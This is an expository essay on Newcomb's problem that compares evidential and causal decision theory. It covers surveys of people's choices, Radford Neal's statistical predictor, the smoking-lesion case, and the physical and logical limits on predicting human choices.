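# Acausal decision theory: prediction, causation and physical law in Newcomb-like problems

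## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of weighing a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result depends on facts the agent is unsure of. Usually an act that helps cause a good outcome is also evidence that the outcome is coming, so the agent reaches the same choice by considering either the act's effects or what it is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a choice that someone has already predicted, these two ways of weighing the act lead to different choices. Acausal decision theory grew out of the dispute over this problem. An acausal argument is an argument that an agent should take account of something the agent's choice does not cause. The word "acausal" does not imply that anything happens without a cause.

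In Newcomb's problem, you face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and you keep whatever is inside. Before you choose, a predictor studies you and forecasts what you will do. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it forecasts two-boxing. Nobody can alter the contents by the time you choose. You know all of this, including that the predictor is usually right.

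| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then published the article that made it famous, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", in 1969. The two principles had both seemed safe, but they conflict in Newcomb's problem. One is to maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The other, dominance, is to prefer an act that turns out better whatever the facts are.

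The statistician Radford Neal states the conditions more exactly in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He writes R for the probability that the forecast is right, and takes it to be the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Only the money matters to you, each dollar counts the same, and you play once, so you have no reputation to build. Given either choice, nothing else you know about yourself should move your estimate of the probability that the forecast is right away from R. This last condition matters because if you knew some fact about yourself that gave the forecast away, you would in effect know what was in the opaque box.

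### Choosing by the best news

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A conditional credence, written P(S | A), is the credence you give to S on the assumption that A is true. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act A by averaging over the possible states of the world S, using credences conditional on the act:

V(A) = sum over all S of P(S | A) × u(S and A)

Here u is the utility of the outcome, which in Newcomb's problem is just the number of dollars. The relevant states are the two possible forecasts. If you take one box, your credence that the predictor foresaw it is R, and if you take both, your credence that the predictor foresaw that is also R. So:

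V(one box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

If the predictor's accuracy R is 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing has one of $101,000. One-boxing has the higher value when 1,000,000R is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R, or R > 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is one half plus the small prize divided by twice the large one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the threshold would be 0.55.

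Nozick wrote in his 1969 article that everyone would presumably take both boxes if the accuracy were 0.6. Neal quotes this remark and thinks Nozick was wrong. A person who takes both boxes at 0.6 and one box at 0.99 is not following EDT with dollars as utilities, because EDT switches to one box at 0.5005. Nor is that person following EDT's main rival, which recommends taking both boxes at every accuracy.

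V measures how glad you would be to learn that you had performed the act. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave EDT its standard form, saw no difference between this and the act's value as something to choose. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes the book's phrase that an agent deciding between two acts "makes the news". Causal decision theorists think the two values can differ. Nearly everyone who woke after the choice with no memory of it would hope to learn that they had taken one box, since nearly all one-boxers are rich. James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, grants this and calls the news value of an act its auspiciousness, but he thinks choice should be guided by efficacy, meaning what the act brings about.

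### Choosing by the best effects

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted by the time of the choice, so the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only the opaque box brings nothing. Taking both pays $1,000 more in either case, however accurate the predictor is.

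This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it, so she had better not study. Her argument fails because studying affects whether she passes. Dominance therefore needs a restriction, and the choice of restriction matters a good deal.

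After Martin Gardner wrote about the problem in *Scientific American*, many readers proposed in letters that we trust dominance only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that your credence in each state is the same whichever act you assume. This rule blocks the dominance argument in the exam case. It also blocks the argument for two boxes, because your credence that the box is full depends heavily on which act you assume. Nozick had already considered and rejected the proposal in 1969, and he gives his reason again in his reply to the letters, which makes up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

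Nozick imagines a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a painful death in the mid-thirties and a bent for scholarship, and the other did not. The son has to choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to die young. Becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball to make an early death less likely. The son's choice of career has no effect on who his father is.

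The gene in this story is a common cause, which is an earlier factor that influences two later things, neither of which influences the other. (Philosophers disagree about what a cause is. Here it is enough to say that one event causes another when it helps to bring it about.) Newcomb's problem appears to have the same structure, with some earlier condition of your mind or character leading to both the forecast and the choice. If so, the restriction that dominance needs is causal. One act causally dominates another when it is better whatever is true of the things that neither act influences. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing.

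The parallel is strong but not perfect. The son knows before he decides that he would rather be a scholar. That preference is already evidence about his genes, and his decision may add little to it. Newcomb's problem excludes such advance evidence, so the choice keeps its full value as evidence. A defender of EDT can therefore choose scholarship over baseball and still take one box. Nozick also warned against settling the hard case by pointing to an easy one. Anyone who offers the parallel must explain why one case feels so much harder, and the explanation must not be a reason to treat the cases differently.

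Whether two-boxing dominates depends on how the states are described. Suppose the columns of the table were "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing would then pay $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, while one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, so neither act would dominate. These states are also probabilistically independent of the acts, since your credence that the predictor is right is R whatever you do. Causal decision theorists reply that the states must be causally independent of the acts, and these are not, because once the prediction has been made, your choice helps determine whether it was right.

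Causal decision theory (CDT) turns the idea into a general rule. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), took Newcomb's problem and cases like it to show that a theory of rational choice has to draw causal distinctions. Lewis's version averages over what he called dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now:

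U(A) = sum over all K of P(K) × u(K and A)

The difference from EDT lies in the weights. P(K) is your credence in the hypothesis K as it stands, not your credence conditional on the act. In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. If p is your credence that it is full, then:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

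If p is one half, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. You may well lower p as you notice yourself leaning towards both boxes, but taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

An earlier version of CDT, which Robert Stalnaker sketched in a letter to Lewis in 1972, uses counterfactuals, which are statements of what would be so if something were different. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981) developed this version from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask, of each act, what would happen if he performed it. To evaluate an act A, you weight each state S by your credence in the counterfactual "if I were to do A, S would obtain". The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, because your act does not cause the forecast, your credence that the forecast would have been one-boxing if you took one box equals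 your credence that it was one-boxing. The same credence goes into the calculation for each act, so two-boxing again comes out ahead by $1,000.

That step depends on reading the counterfactual as holding the past fixed and varying only the act. But people sometimes say things like "if I were to take one box, I would have to be the kind of person the predictor expected to take one box". This is a backtracking counterfactual, which lets the past differ in a way that leads to the supposed act. If the formula uses backtracking counterfactuals, the weights can become R and 1 − R again, and one-boxing comes out ahead. Gibbard and Harper's formula is causal only if it excludes the backtracking reading.

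Excluding it is easy enough to justify when the past leaves more than one choice open. It is harder to justify under determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. A law of nature is a general truth about how the physical world behaves, of the kind physics tries to state, though philosophers disagree about what makes such a truth a law. If determinism is true, the actual past and laws allow only one choice, so supposing a different choice means supposing that something in the past or the laws was different.

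### Three questions about the predictor

Writers on Newcomb's problem often fail to distinguish three questions: whether such predictions can exist, whether the choice influences them in any sense, and whether the link between choice and prediction should matter to a rational agent. So much of the disagreement about the problem is not about EDT and CDT.

People have long doubted that such a predictor could exist. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* with a solution, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more held that the idea of the predictor leads to a contradiction. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who usually defends EDT, as saying that the problem describes a science-fictional situation no real person will ever face. Neal disagrees, arguing that ordinary statistical patterns could give a predictor an accuracy above 0.5005. Whether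 choices can be predicted is a separate question from whether they are determined. Nozick pointed out that the laws might fix every event and yet be impossible to compute with, and that a being who could somehow see ahead might predict choices that nothing had determined. A predictable choice can also be free in the everyday sense, since you can still reconsider and change your mind in front of the boxes.

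The question of what to do would remain even if no such predictor could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia holds that decision theory should cover all possible decision problems, realistic or not, and adds that realistic cases with the same structure are plentiful. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Two people who reason alike are in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Each player's cooperation is strong evidence that the other will cooperate but has no effect on whether they do. EDT and CDT therefore disagree in this case too, although it involves no predictor.

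Several of Gardner's readers suggested that if anyone built a working predictor, we might have to reconsider whether causes can come after their effects. If your choice does cause the earlier forecast, CDT itself recommends one box at any R above 0.5005, because taking one box is then a way of getting the million into the box. This argument for one-boxing is still causal, even though the causation runs backward. Nozick and Neal both set backward causation aside to consider the question about rationality on its own.

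Suppose the predictor exists and the choice has no influence on the forecast. Two people can agree on every fact about the boxes, the predictor and what causes what, and still disagree about whether the link between choice and forecast should count in the decision. Followers of EDT count every evidential link, while followers of CDT count only causal ones. There are other positions. Functional decision theory, for example, supports one-boxing because the choice and the forecast depend on the same algorithm, not because one is evidence for the other.

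### What people choose

Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of the profession, 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Most of the rest were undecided or held some other view. Another 714 people, two in five of all respondents, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists lean much further towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the data, counts 48 of them, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% one. It calls these specialists "astonishingly wrong". The group is small, however, and the figures do not show whether expertise leads people to two-boxing or whether two-boxers are more likely to become decision theorists.

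Non-philosophers, by contrast, have usually favoured taking one box. Among those first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a fuller count, in which 483 of 652 readers chose one box, and two small experiments with similar results. In 1979, 17 of 19 participants took one box. In 1992, when the predictor was a computer program working from a database, 26 of 40 did.

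Some of those one-boxers may have been answering the question about influence. A majority took one box in the paper's own first experiment, but a majority took both in its second, which did more to rule out backward causation. The lay two-boxers were not necessarily causal decision theorists, however. The experimenters also asked participants which choice they would rather learn they had made. They expected two-boxers to hope for the news that they had taken one box, as Joyce would, but the two-boxers did not distinguish between the choice to make and the news to hope for.

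## How a predictor could work from statistics alone

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky described an experiment that used a fictitious computer program as the predictor. The 40 participants first answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemma games. The experimenters then told them that a program from MIT had studied their answers and predicted whether they would take only a box that might hold 250 points, or that box and another 20 points. They also told them that 92% of the people who took one box had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Given this record, 65% of the participants took one box.

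Afterwards Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. It was right for 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With prizes of 20 and 250 points, EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 0.54, so a real program using this rule would have been accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal points out that 70% is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky tested the rule on the same 40 people they used to find it. He still thinks a genuine version of the experiment is possible.

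Others have doubted that any real situation could qualify. Neal quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything the problem seems to specify. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez examined and rejected all the real-life cases that philosophers had proposed. He asked for a "fully described decision problem", with a convincing explanation of how a rational person could come to have the credences it requires. Neal himself wrote in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the only plausible way to predict accurately was to measure and simulate a person's brain. He still believes this about near-perfect prediction, but no longer about the lower accuracy that Newcomb's problem needs.

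### Predicting from a category's record

Most habits and preferences differ between groups on average, so philosophy students probably take one box at a different rate from everyone else. Neal's predictor sorts people into categories using ordinary facts about them, and predicts from how often people in each category take one box. For example, it might use whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres, which gives 16 categories. These facts need not cause the choice. Height might be useful only because it is a clue to a person's sex.

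Neal works through an example with just two categories. The larger contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The smaller contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. In a population of 1,000, that gives:

| | Take one box | Take both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

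The obvious method is to predict the majority choice in each category, which is two-boxing in the larger and one-boxing in the smaller. This is right for 110 of the 150 one-boxers (an accuracy of 0.733) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (0.894).

Neal's definition of the problem requires the same accuracy for both choices, so the predictor has to randomise. It still predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category, but now also predicts it for a random 13.9% of the larger one. As a result, it predicts about six more one-boxers correctly and about 105 more two-boxers incorrectly. Both accuracies are then 0.770, the highest equal accuracy possible with these categories. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is about $770,000 for one-boxing and about $231,000 for two-boxing.

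EDT's recommendation depends on the predictor's accuracy for each choice separately, so the change can be useful even though it lowers the total number of correct predictions from 870 to 770. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls first thinking that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90% of the time by always predicting that. Such a predictor would be wrong about every one-boxer and would never fill the opaque box, so EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The accuracies for the two choices need not be exactly equal, since EDT also favours one box when they are 0.733 and 0.894.

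A predictor can achieve impressive accuracy with crude information. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. Neal calculates that the predictor can correctly predict 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers by predicting one-boxing for 94% of that category and for nobody else. Yet most of the people whose boxes it fills will take both boxes, since most people in the category do.

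The hard part is learning how often each category of people takes one box, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. Neal's predictor therefore lies to a sample of people, telling them that they face a predictor of some accuracy R, perhaps bribing others to testify to its record, and watches what they choose. If the results would not allow a real accuracy of R, it tries a lower figure on new people. Eventually it should find a figure that it can achieve when people believe it. Neal admits that the process might find no such figure above 0.5005, but sees no reason to expect people to become less predictable as the stated accuracy falls.

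A predictor that used 20 yes-or-no facts would sort people into more than a million categories, and would need hundreds of millions of participants to measure directly how people in each category choose. Neal suggests using a simpler statistical model to estimate each person's chance of taking one box, then grouping people with similar estimates and measuring how often each group takes one box.

### How much the chooser may know

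The predictor's accuracy must also hold given everything you know about yourself. Suppose you know that you are in the smaller category and that the predictor always predicts one-boxing for it. You then know that the opaque box is full, so your credence that the prediction is right is 1 if you take one box and 0 if you take both. If you know instead that you are in the larger category, you know that the box has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever you do. In either case, your choice is no longer evidence about the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

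If you know all the figures but not your own category, the problem survives. Before choosing, you have a credence of 0.2 that you are in the smaller category. If you take one box, this rises to 110/150, or 0.733, and if you take both it falls to 90/850, or 0.106. Your credence that the box is full therefore depends on your choice:

P(full | one box) = 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

P(full | both boxes) = 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230

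This calculation assumes that you see yourself as typical. Your choice is linked to the prediction here because it is evidence of what kind of person you are, which the predictor has already acted on.

You may also know your category but have little idea how its members choose. Your own choice is then evidence about theirs. Neal shows that if the categories are equally large and you have no other way to tell them apart, your credence that the prediction is right is exactly R, the predictor's overall accuracy. When the sizes differ, your credence can differ from R. If R is 0.7 and the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, one set of starting assumptions gives a credence of 0.717 for people in the larger category and 0.631 for those in the smaller.

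A chooser can easily know enough to work out the prediction before choosing. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), who argue for one-boxing, imagine a game show on which a philosophy student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The predictor had asked only whether she studied philosophy, and her friends had just scoffed at another contestant for taking one box. Neal replies that she could have worked out that the box was empty before she chose, so this is not a Newcomb problem. A similar problem arises when people randomise. Suppose half of all people decide to take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart will be right 80% of the time, but once you have settled on 0.8, you can infer that your box is full.

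Neal regards private knowledge as the greatest threat to his construction. If you have just thought of an unusual argument for taking both boxes, you may doubt that a predictor working from your height and education foresaw it. The predictor can reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret or making them narrow, but nobody could include everything a real person knows in Neal's calculations. The dispute remains even if private knowledge lowers the accuracy somewhat, because EDT favours one box whenever your credence that the box is full is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. You would have to think yourself very unusual for the difference to fall that low.

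This largely meets Bermúdez's challenge. Neal describes the mechanism fully and explains where the credences come from, although only for simplified people. He does not really answer Mackie, who asked what could causally explain a highly accurate predictor's success. He also does not refute Ahmed's remark that no real person will ever face the problem, since he agrees that cost and ethics will probably prevent anyone from staging it. But his argument needs only a case that we can imagine without magic or future technology.

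Wolfgang Schwarz (2021), in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, thinks even less is necessary. In his view, you face Newcomb's problem if you believe that someone has predicted your choice, even if no one has, so Shafir and Tversky's participants arguably did face it. Schwarz also describes a version in which you have swallowed a pill that stops you forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter tells you that you had the same pill and the same choice yesterday, and that the opaque box holds $1,000 for your favourite charity today only if you took one box then. The predictor needs only a record of what you did in the same situation and can do without a theory of your mind.

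### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers have also looked for medical cases, hoping that people would agree about them more than they do about Newcomb's problem. In the best known, the smoking lesion, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. (Smoking does cause lung cancer, but the case depends on what Susan believes.) She would enjoy smoking whether or not she gets cancer, but she cares much more about avoiding cancer. Nearly everyone thinks she should smoke. CDT recommends smoking, because it is better for her whether or not she has the lesion. EDT seems to recommend against it, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion.

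The usual reply on behalf of EDT is the tickle defence. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by making them want to, and Susan can tell whether she has this desire, or "tickle". If she has it, she has already had the bad news, and smoking adds nothing:

P(lesion | desire and smoking) = P(lesion | desire)

Her knowledge of the desire screens off the lesion from the act, which means the act no longer gives her evidence about the lesion, so EDT tells her to smoke. Ahmed applies similar reasoning to Shafir and Tversky's experiment. If participants thought the program worked by detecting their initial inclinations, which they could notice for themselves, EDT would have told them to take both boxes. Neal sees little reason to believe that participants thought the program worked this way.

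The defence assumes that the lesion works through desires and that Susan knows what hers are. Schwarz doubts the second assumption. Decision theory requires people to choose in line with their desires, but not to know what those desires are. Ahmed suggests that Susan would discover the desire as she deliberated. Schwarz answers that smoking remains bad news until she has made up her mind, and by then the discovery is too late to help her decide.

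In a more detailed case from Schwarz, a gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You do not have the gene but do not know this. You would slightly prefer to smoke and strongly prefer to avoid cancer. Since every carrier smokes, abstaining would show that you do not have the cancer-causing gene, so under EDT you should abstain. Schwarz thinks this is clearly bad advice but is not certain that the case is coherent. The case requires you to be unsure whether you have an overwhelming desire.

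Neal avoids the tickle defence in a different way. He supposes that everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts about the lesion, but that the lesion affects how people make decisions. Those who have it tend to reason according to CDT, and so they smoke. No tickle comes before the decision, so EDT seems to imply that you should abstain. Ahmed had called this kind of lesion absurd, because a lesion that caused smoking would also do so among people who had never heard of it. Neal replies that we can imagine that everyone has heard of it. He admits that his story is implausible, but thinks it is not much less plausible than the original.

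His version is also closer to Newcomb's problem, which specifies what everyone wants and believes about the set-up. People differ in how they reason from there, and they may not know what they will conclude until they have finished. The tickle defence may answer the original smoking objection to EDT, but it gives no general reason to think EDT and CDT will agree.

### An impersonal Newcomb problem

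Neal still needs to persuade people who would smoke but take one box. He introduces an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. If most people in the population would take one box, the predictor fills every opaque box, and otherwise it fills none. You know that, say, 80% of the population would make the same choice, but not which choice. Neal suggests drawing people from a population they know little about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

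If you begin with no idea which choice is more popular and see yourself as typical, your own choice is evidence about the majority:

P(majority takes one box | you take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But either everyone's opaque box is full or no one's is, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The one-boxers expected more money than the two-boxers did only because each person took their own choice as a sign of what everyone else would do. Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma and the decision whether to vote in a large election are more like this problem than the standard one.

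A one-boxer could object that the standard problem is different because one-boxers leave it richer. In Neal's two-category example, one-boxers average about $770,000 and two-boxers about $231,000. But within each category the two-boxers do better. In the smaller category every box is full, so one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers $1,001,000. In the larger category one-boxers average about $139,000 and two-boxers about $140,000. The one-boxers are richer overall because a larger share of them belong to the category whose boxes the predictor always fills. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The category predictor in effect runs two impersonal problems side by side, and you do not know which one you are in.

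This makes it clear that taking one box does not help to fill it. EDT's defenders already accept that, so the point does not refute them.

### Learning the cause before choosing

The philosopher John Pollock tried to close this gap in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010). In the central case, as Neal describes it, the predictor relies on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers, and fills the box only for people with the one-boxing variant. Before choosing, you can take a test that reveals your variant. Pollock argues that once you know the result, you should take both boxes whatever it is, so you should also take both without the test and should not pay $500 for it.

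The argument relies on the sure-thing principle: if you would prefer an option whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer it before you know the answer. People often violate this principle. Shafir and Tversky found that many players in a Prisoner's Dilemma compete when they know their opponent's choice, whichever it was, but cooperate when they do not know it. They describe this as "quasi-magical" thinking and suspect that it explains some one-boxing too.

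Neal thinks that uncertainty about the causes makes it easier to make the mistake of taking only one box. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor might use church lists, library loans or bowling scores, and you would not know how any of them relates to your choice. Neal argues that if you knew every causal link, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the links are, he concludes that you should take both even without knowing them.

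Ahmed rejects this step in a reply to Pollock that Neal quotes, arguing that you face different problems before and after the test. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test, so the rational act can change once you learn the cause. Assuming that this change in evidence makes no difference means assuming that only causal links matter, which is the point in dispute. I think this is right as a reply to Pollock, because the sure-thing principle is a form of dominance and the two sides disagree about when dominance applies.

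Neal argues that in his version of the smoking case, EDT would recommend paying to find out whether you have the lesion and then smoking whatever the result, which he calls clearly irrational. He thinks the same reasoning counts against paying in Newcomb's problem. But whether EDT recommends paying depends on what paying is evidence of. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 and the two gene variants are equally common. If your decision to take the test is not evidence about your variant, paying $500 and then taking both boxes has an expected value of $500,500. Taking one box untested is worth $900,000, so EDT recommends not paying. Paying has the higher expected value only if it is almost as strong evidence of a full box as one-boxing is. That could happen if followers of CDT never pay, because paying would then be evidence that you don't follow CDT.

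When taking the test is not such a sign, EDT has a different problem. It recommends refusing even a free test, because the result would lead you to take both boxes, and the expected value of that plan is only $501,000. Ahmed's distinction between the choices before and after the test makes this consistent, but a follower of EDT still has to avoid free, accurate information about the box.

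## Near-perfect prediction and the limits set by physics and logic

Nozick wrote in 1969 that it was crucial for the predictor to be almost certain to be right, and the case for taking one box feels stronger at an accuracy of 0.9999 than at the category predictor's 0.77. Using more facts about each person would raise the accuracy only up to a point, because with enough facts everyone ends up in a category of their own and the predictor has no record of how similar people chose. It must then work out the choice from how that person's brain operates, so Neal thinks that accuracy near 0.9999 would take a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. The simulation would also have to include the room, because the choice might depend on whether a pencil breaks during a calculation.

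People whose minds are made up, such as philosophers who have defended two-boxing for decades, could work out the prediction as easily as the student on the game show could, so admitting only them would not help. The predictor has to foresee the choices of people who cannot yet tell what they will choose.

Brain scans are far from allowing near-perfect prediction of people's choices. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviews the evidence in an essay on physics and free will, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013). In one experiment, researchers used scans taken at least four seconds ahead to predict, with about 60% accuracy, which of two buttons a person would press. Aaronson had once written a crude program that used the pattern of a person's earlier key presses to guess which of two keys they would press next, and it was right about 70% of the time.

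### Measuring and computing a person

In classical physics, every particle has a definite position and velocity, and deterministic laws govern how they change. Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would be possible in such a world. The predictor could measure every molecule in your body as precisely as it liked without disturbing you, then calculate what you would do. It would have to seal the room against outside influences and finish the calculation before you began to deliberate. If its computer were too slow, it could in theory delay you by putting you in a strong gravitational field, where time runs more slowly.

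Computing power sets no limit on prediction in principle. Aaronson points out that one agent can simulate another with only slightly more computing power than the other. Measurement is harder, because in chaotic systems small errors grow quickly. If an error in the starting data doubles every second, it is about 10^30 times as large after 100 seconds, and each extra second of forecast requires the predictor to halve its initial error. In a classical world, chaos makes prediction harder but never impossible, because the predictor can always measure more precisely.

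Quantum theory changes this in two ways. First, even a complete description of a radioactive atom gives only the probability that it will decay in the next minute. Aaronson regards this randomness as settled by experiments on entangled particles, unless distant parts of the universe are correlated in just the way needed to make the results misleading. Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic version of quantum theory, but it gives the same predictions as the standard theory and so would not help a predictor.

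A participant could use this chance deliberately, by taking one box only if a Geiger counter clicks within a period that gives it a 50% chance of clicking. Nobody could then predict the choice with more than 50% accuracy. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal mentions another rule, which he credits to Aaronson, under which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p if the participant plans to take one box with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the two theories still disagree, even though the predictor may be right only half the time.

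Chance may also enter ordinary deliberation unintentionally. A neuron fires when channels in its membrane let sodium ions through, and neuroscientists model the opening and closing of these channels as random. Aaronson quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who says we do not know how much of this randomness comes from amplified quantum events and how much from ordinary molecular motion.

### The no-cloning theorem

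The second change is that quantum theory limits what a predictor can learn about your present state. The no-cloning theorem shows that no physical process can take a system in an arbitrary unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state. The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β fix the probabilities of measurement results. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly onto a blank qubit. Quantum processes are linear, which means that the machine must treat each part of a combination as it would treat that part alone. Given the combination, it therefore produces:

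α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two true copies would instead be:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

These match only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails whenever both are nonzero. Measuring the qubit first does not help because a measurement gives a single yes-or-no result and destroys the rest of the information about α and β.

A predictor therefore cannot copy your exact physical state while leaving you as you were. Neal accepts that this rules out perfect simulation. But the theorem does not show that a predictor needs a perfect copy. The processes that make up thought may depend only on coarse features of the brain, such as how strongly its neurons are connected, and a predictor might measure these well enough without harming you. Digital computers, for example, are also made of quantum matter, but engineers design them so that only coarse, copyable states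 affect the computation. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an AI program exactly, run the copy on a faster machine in the same artificial surroundings and predict the original's choice perfectly.

Whether brains are similar enough is an open empirical question. Aaronson asks how long a microscopic disturbance, such as a single photon absorbed near one ion channel, would take to change what a person does. If it takes days, it is unlikely to spoil a prediction based on measurements made an hour before you choose, but if it takes seconds, it might. *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will* (2022) concludes more firmly that no computer could fully predict a person's actions from a description of her brain. But Newcomb's problem requires much less than full prediction, since the predictor only has to predict one choice between two options.

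The predictor must be more precise when more people are close to undecided. If it predicts 99 choices in 100 with certainty and the other is a toss-up, its accuracy is 0.995. To reach 0.9999, no more than one choice in 5,000 could be a toss-up. Neal suspects that a good simulation is possible in principle, but that some people would still quite often choose differently from their simulations. If so, an accuracy of 0.99 is much more believable than one of 0.9999.

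### Predictions that people can defy

Announcing a prediction can also make it false, no matter how much the predictor knows or how precisely it can measure. The philosopher Jenann Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light that takes in a prediction of which light it will flash, and then flashes the other (Ismael 2019, *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*). Anyone could build such a counterpredictive device, and it can be completely deterministic. A person can follow the same rule. A prediction announced to an agent like this can come true only if the agent malfunctions.

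*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) argues that this is compatible with determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future from them. According to the paper, determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict everything in it, but not that an observer inside it could. An outsider could easily predict the flashing box, because the outsider's forecast never reaches it. When the predictor has to announce its forecast, the announcement becomes one of the causes of the result.

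Ismael adds that nobody inside the universe could collect all the facts that fix a future event. In Newtonian physics, you would have to know that you had left nothing out, since one more object could change what happens next. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so tomorrow's events can depend on things so distant that no signal from them has reached you today. These limits apply to secret predictions too, but they only rule out a guarantee of being right. A predictor that has sealed the room well against outside influences could still be right nearly every time.

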